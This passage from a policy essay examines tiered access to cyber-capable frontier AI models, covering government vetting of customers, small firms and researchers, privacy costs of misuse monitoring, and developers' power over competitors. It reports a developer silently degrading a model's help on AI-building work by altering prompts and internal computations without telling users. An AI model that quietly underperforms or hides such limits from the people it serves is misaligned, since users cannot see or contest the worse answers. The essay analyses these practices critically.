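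OpenAI complied with the arrangement but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", and that it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. By August, Sol was OpenAI's general model, so this tier was temporary. But a few weeks' delay can matter to a small security firm whose larger competitor is already using the model.

Earlier in June, the administration had announced a broader policy in an executive order, which provided for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers' participation was nominally voluntary, and officials approved the customers for Sol before finishing the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding which companies got access: "No law. No process. No oversight."

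The White House said on 26 June that it was continuing to work with AI developers on the challenges of scaling up a fast-growing technology, but in the statement as reported by AsiaOne, it didn't explain how officials chose the customers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming officials by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he conceded that the concern had some basis. Developers who stress a model's danger to justify their own tiers can expect governments to act on those warnings.

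Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards so that it could test them, and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Such a law could protect customers from sudden decisions, and smaller developers from rules negotiated by larger ones. It could also make a poorly chosen restriction harder to remove.

### Small firms, researchers and other countries

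Large organisations got access first. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined Trusted Access for Cyber by April. Eight of them are banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others are large technology or security companies. These firms protect many people and are easy to identify, but they already have more security staff than a school or small clinic.

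Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners by how far the damage from an attack on them could spread. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand. Repairs to widely used software help many of the others, but they don't fix problems in an organisation's own setup, such as a hospital's badly configured network.

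One response is to subsidise smaller users' access. In April, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for its models, though the first four recipients were specialist security firms, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep. OpenAI's *Daybreak* later advertised $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits help with the cost of running a model, but a small organisation also needs someone who can check the model's findings and install the repairs safely.

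Security companies can provide that help. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes giving models to security companies to build into products and services that defenders already use. This is probably the quickest way to reach a hospital that has no security experts, but the hospital then depends on a vendor's prices and choice of customers. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, three of the vendors Axios lists, were also among the 17 companies in April, so early access gave them a head start in selling these services.

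Independent researchers are harder to serve this way, because their work often involves testing things that no product covers and they have fewer of the documents reviewers ask for. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by accepting individuals in both Daybreak tiers, but Anthropic limits them to its lowest cyber tier. A researcher with years of unpaid work on public software may be a better candidate than a new employee of an approved firm but still get less access.

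Tiered access may create work for volunteer maintainers whether or not they have access themselves. People who do have access can send them hundreds of reports about their software, and the maintainers have to decide which are real. Anthropic reduces that work when it checks a flaw before reporting it, but by late May it had reported 1,129 unchecked flaws at maintainers' request. OpenAI also helps by attaching patches, but neither practice adds people who understand the code well enough to accept a repair.

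Organisations outside the United States have less certain access. The group that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to expand further. Ten days later, the export order showed that the US government could withdraw access from all foreign nationals at once. When Mythos became available again, only US organisations could use it at first. An electricity company outside the US might reasonably prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can switch off, even if Mythos would find more of the flaws in its systems.

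### What monitoring costs in privacy

The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June covered all business traffic on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. This went well beyond monitoring the approved users of the permissive variant. A law firm that used Fable only to summarise contracts could no longer do so without leaving a record.

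Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to delete almost all of it after 30 days. These rules reduce the risk, but customers still have to trust Anthropic's staff and security. The risk is greater for security work, because a conversation may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who stole those records would learn ways into approved customers' systems.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring could now give governments some view of how customers use the models. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse. It did not promise to hand over customers' conversations, but foreign customers in particular may worry about how much detail those reports would include.

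Anthropic said its planned system for customer-controlled storage, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would give customers the same privacy as zero data retention while preventing misuse. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. If the safeguards work as promised, many businesses will no longer have to choose between privacy and a capable model, though individuals and small firms may not qualify.

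The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that Daybreak customers could continue to opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their work. Someone who looks for flaws in a client's software has good reason to opt out, but doing so doesn't stop OpenAI from monitoring the work for misuse.

### The power to choose winners

A security firm with access to a permissive model variant can offer better tests than a rival without it, so whoever controls access also influences competition. Axios has called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Both companies also sell their own security products, Claude Security and Codex Security, so they may have to judge applications from competitors. Nobody has shown that either company rejected a competitor for commercial reasons, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if one had.

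Fable 5 has had one safeguard that more directly protects Anthropic's business. At launch, Anthropic said it would limit the model's help with some work on building advanced AI, without telling users when it did so. The methods included changing users' prompts and adjusting the model's internal computations. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing those terms would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break them.

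Willison, a software developer, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. A hidden limit is harder for a rival to evade. But a legitimate researcher who gets a worse answer may blame the model or her own idea, and she can't report a false positive she never sees. Even if the limits affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand, those could include most of the small laboratories that study AI independently.

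Moving these decisions to a government doesn't necessarily make them fairer. Shevlane suggested that public bodies could set access rules to keep developers from gaining too much power, but in June 2026 the US government chose customers for GPT-5.6 Sol without a finished framework. By October, Anthropic had published its entry requirements for the Cyber Verification Program. A firm that Anthropic rejects can compare its application with those requirements, while a company left off the Sol list had little way of knowing what it lacked.
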